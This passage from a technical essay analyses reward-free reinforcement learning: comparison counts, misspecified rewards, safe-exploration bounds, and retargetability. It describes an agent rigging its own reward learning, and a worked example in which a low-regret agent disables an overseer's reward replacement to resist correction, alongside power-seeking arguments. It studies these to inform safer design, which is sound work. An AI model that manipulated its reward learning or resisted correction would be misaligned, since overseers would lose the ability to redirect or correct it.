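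With 10 features, 100 states and 4 actions, REGIME therefore needs about 150 times fewer comparisons than trajectory pairs if total rewards are at most 1. If each of 10 steps can earn a reward of 1, the κ²d² term dominates both counts, so REGIME no longer needs fewer comparisons than trajectory pairs.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between single actions. The exponential then depends on the most reward that one wrong action can lose, which is often much less than the total reward. But the person has to judge each action by what would follow if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. Leike and colleagues point out that this kind of feedback requires users to know roughly how to do the task, a requirement that reward modelling was meant to avoid.

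Later work looks for other ways to reduce the number of comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses the exponential factor. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose comparisons in batches so that several people can answer at once. They report results competitive with training on the true reward.

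Some methods don't strictly separate learning capabilities from specifying the objective. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, collect feedback on the reward differences that matter most for improving the current policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) favours responses that past comparisons cover poorly. With some information about the objective, an agent can avoid queries about differences that won't affect its behaviour.

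Safety is another argument for keeping the phases apart. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its reward and maximises it at the same time may manipulate the learning, for example by steering it towards a reward that is easier to earn. The paper calls a learning process unriggable if the agent can't steer it in this way. REGIME picks its trajectories before it has any estimate of the reward, so at that stage it has no objective that manipulation could serve. This protection ends if the agent keeps learning its reward after it starts to pursue one.

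### When the stated reward is wrong

A guarantee that holds for every reward also holds for rewards that nobody should have specified, and the harm that specifying the wrong reward can do depends on the size of the mistake.

Suppose the reward the designer states never differs by more than δ at any step from the one the designer intends. Over H steps, the return of any policy under one reward then differs from its return under the other by at most Hδ. The earlier argument about planning in an inaccurate model works here too, with the stated reward in place of the model. It counts the error of Hδ twice, once for the agent's policy and once for the best policy under the intended reward, and adds ε because the agent is ε-optimal for the stated reward. The regret under the intended reward is therefore at most

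ε + 2Hδ

With 10 steps and ε = 0.2, an error of δ = 0.01 per step raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.4. At δ = 0.49, the bound reaches 10, which is the largest possible return, so it no longer rules anything out. More exploration reduces ε but not δ.

The condition must hold at every step, not just on average. A reward model can be accurate in almost every state and still give a high reward to one harmful state, and an agent that plans well will go there. REGIME's proof does not require accuracy everywhere, because it controls the errors that affect comparisons between policies. But it assumes that people's answers reflect the intended reward. If people overlook a harm when comparing trajectories, the fitted reward leaves it out too.

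A large δ doesn't always make the chosen policy worse. The rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0) differ by 0.9 on outcome A but have the same best policy. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and Gleave (2023) define distances between reward functions that account for this and prove that these distances bound worst-case regret from above and below. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes one version, which standardises the two reward functions, rescales each to length 1 and takes half the distance between them.

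When the stated reward has a large error, better preparation can make the outcome worse. Suppose the designer intends the reward (1, 1, 0), to avoid C, but reverses the sign and states (0, 0, 1). An agent that knows all six lotteries takes "favours C", which returns 0.2 under the intended reward, the lowest of any action. If the agent had learned only "favours A", it would get 0.9.

The guarantee covers every reward r that lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so it also covers 1 − r. The dataset that gives a policy within ε of the best for r therefore also gives one within ε of the worst for r.

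### Objectives that pretraining already favours

Designers often narrow the range of tasks before they state any reward. Tabular exploration comes closest to fully separating learning from the choice of objective, but even there someone has to decide what counts as a state. If a robot's sensors don't record whether a person is nearby, no reward can depend on it. Existing datasets narrow the range further, since they mostly cover what earlier agents were trying to do. A reward prior also determines which tasks an agent practises. *BFM-Zero* (2025), a humanoid agent, also pushes its policies towards motion-capture recordings during pretraining.

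The choice of features can have the same effect less visibly. Touati and colleagues note that the best features are those in which later rewards are linear, but that without knowledge of the tasks, the features have to be chosen by some outside criterion. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) observes that the policies from successor features depend only on the features' linear span, the set of all their weighted sums. The choice of span therefore determines which differences between rewards the agent can act on.

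This can make a correction fail. Suppose a lottery agent has two features, a constant and a number that is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and the three outcomes appear equally often in its labelled data. Under the reward (1, 0, 0), it takes "favours A". The designer notices that the agent ends in C a tenth of the time and adds a penalty of 10 for C. Least squares puts the whole penalty into the constant, so the agent still takes "favours A", and would do so even if the penalty were 1,000. With the penalty of 10, its return is −0.2, while "splits A and B" would return 0.5.

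Such biases can also be useful. For example, an agent that imitates human movement may be bad at tasks that require dangerous contortions. But designers rarely choose a feature span or dataset for what it excludes, and nothing guarantees that the excluded objectives are the harmful ones.

### Exploring before anyone has said what to avoid

An agent that explores to prepare for every reward visits dangerous states as well as safe ones. In the example with 100 states and 10 steps, if some policy can always reach a particular state, then on average at least one in every 2,000 episodes in the dataset from Jin and colleagues' algorithm visits that state.

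If pretraining happens in a simulator, as with BFM-Zero, these visits harm nobody. In the real world, someone must specify what the agent should avoid before it explores, and that is already part of the objective.

In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) present SWEET, a framework for safe exploration. Each state-action pair has a cost, scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. In every episode, the agent must follow a policy whose expected total cost is at most a threshold τ. It starts with a baseline policy whose expected total cost is known to be below τ by a margin κ. Huang and colleagues argue that the agent cannot start safely without such knowledge, but that many engineering systems already have a suitable policy.

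At first the agent follows the baseline, or stays close to it, until its model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost, plus a bound on the model's error, is below the threshold, and follows the one with the largest error bound because it can learn the most from that policy.

The agent can learn about a policy it isn't allowed to follow by mixing it with a safe baseline policy. Suppose that following the risky policy one time in eight, and the baseline otherwise, keeps the expected cost below τ. Huang and colleagues choose a concave error bound, so the bound for the mixture is at least an eighth of the bound for the risky policy. Once the bound for the mixture is small, the error for the risky policy is at most eight times that bound.

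The lotteries show that a "safe" agent can still reach a costly outcome. Suppose reaching C has a cost of 1, the threshold τ is 0.1, and the baseline is "splits A and B", which never reaches C. "Favours C" has an expected cost of 0.8, so the agent may take it almost one time in eight and reach C in up to a tenth of episodes without violating the constraint. Because the threshold must be above zero, the framework can't express a rule that the agent must never reach C.

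In the planning phase, the agent can receive a new reward together with a new constraint, and its policy meets the constraint in full, not just to within ε. Huang and colleagues prove all of this with high probability. If only exploration has a constraint, the number of episodes is of order

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

up to logarithms, where Δ is the gap between the threshold and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Returns here are at most 1, so the earlier accuracy of 2% is ε = 0.02. The table assumes that the safest policy has no cost and that κ is half of τ.

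| Threshold τ | Episodes | Largest expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10⁹ | No limit |
| 0.1 | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The title's claim of "nearly no additional" depends on treating the margins as constants, but the most dangerous applications need small margins. The last column gives a bound on total harm, which is the threshold multiplied by the number of episodes. A stricter threshold makes each episode safer but raises this bound because the agent may need so many more episodes, though a real run could stop much earlier.

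*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) measures how far the cost exceeds a threshold at each step, so a safe step can't make up for a dangerous one. Its agent learns the costs from noisy feedback and is meant to keep the total violation small, though not zero.

### Who can change the objective

An agent that is ready for every reward is easy to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study this property, which they call retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that uses a parameter, such as a reward function, to choose between two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from the first set to the second if, for every parameter that leads to the first, n different rearrangements of that parameter lead to the second. No two of these parameters may share any of these rearrangements.

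Their theorem states that at least n times as many rearrangements of any given parameter then favour the second set as favour the first. This follows because each rearrangement that favours the first set can be matched with n that favour the second, without using any of them twice.

One of their examples is a simplified game of Pac-Man that ends in death, a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is worth the most in two of them, so an agent that maximises value dies in those two and survives in the other four. An agent that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

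Better training can make an agent more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the older learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items in other rooms cannot get it to go there. Turner and Tadepalli argue, partly informally, that an algorithm that explores well can be redirected to those rooms. Reward-free exploration aims to produce agents that can be redirected in this way.

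The theorem counts rearrangements equally, but people don't pick rewards by shuffling values among outcomes, so it doesn't give the probability that a deployed agent would avoid being shut down. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly speculate that advanced training would produce agents whose internal goals lead them to seek power in the real world. They also say their results don't prove that anyone will build such agents.

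An agent that an overseer can easily redirect between tasks may still resist correction during a task. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for a job that lasts 10 steps. After step 5, the overseer will replace its reward and the agent will stop doing the job, unless it has spent one step disabling the replacement. Under the original reward, the agent's return is 5 if it accepts the replacement and 9 if it disables it. Because accepting lowers the return by 4, an agent with a regret of at most 0.2 can accept with a probability of at most 5%. So if the environment allows the agent to disable the replacement, guaranteeing regret this low for every reward requires the agent to resist correction under this one.

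The overseer could specify a different reward, such as one that also gives the agent 1 per step after it accepts the change. Accepting would then return 10 and disabling would still return 9, so the best policy would accept. The overseer could also change rewards only between episodes, through a channel that no action can affect. Either solution has to be in place before the agent starts to act on a reward.

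Making an agent easy to redirect also helps people with harmful aims. After pretraining, specifying a new objective may take only a formula or some labelled states, and the proofs apply regardless of who supplies them. Leike and colleagues leave open whose preferences an agent should follow, and describe their approach as agnostic about the ethical, legal and social framework.

Screening rewards for harmful objectives is hard because a reward that leads to harm can look harmless. If outcome C is harmful, the reward (0, 0, 1) is plainly suspicious, but (0.9, 0.9, 1) also makes "favours C" the best action, even though its values are almost equal. Screening the policy would be safer. An agent with an accurate model can predict before acting that this policy ends in C 80% of the time, and an operator could then refuse to run it. But the check depends on the model's accuracy, and anyone with their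 own copy of the agent can skip it.
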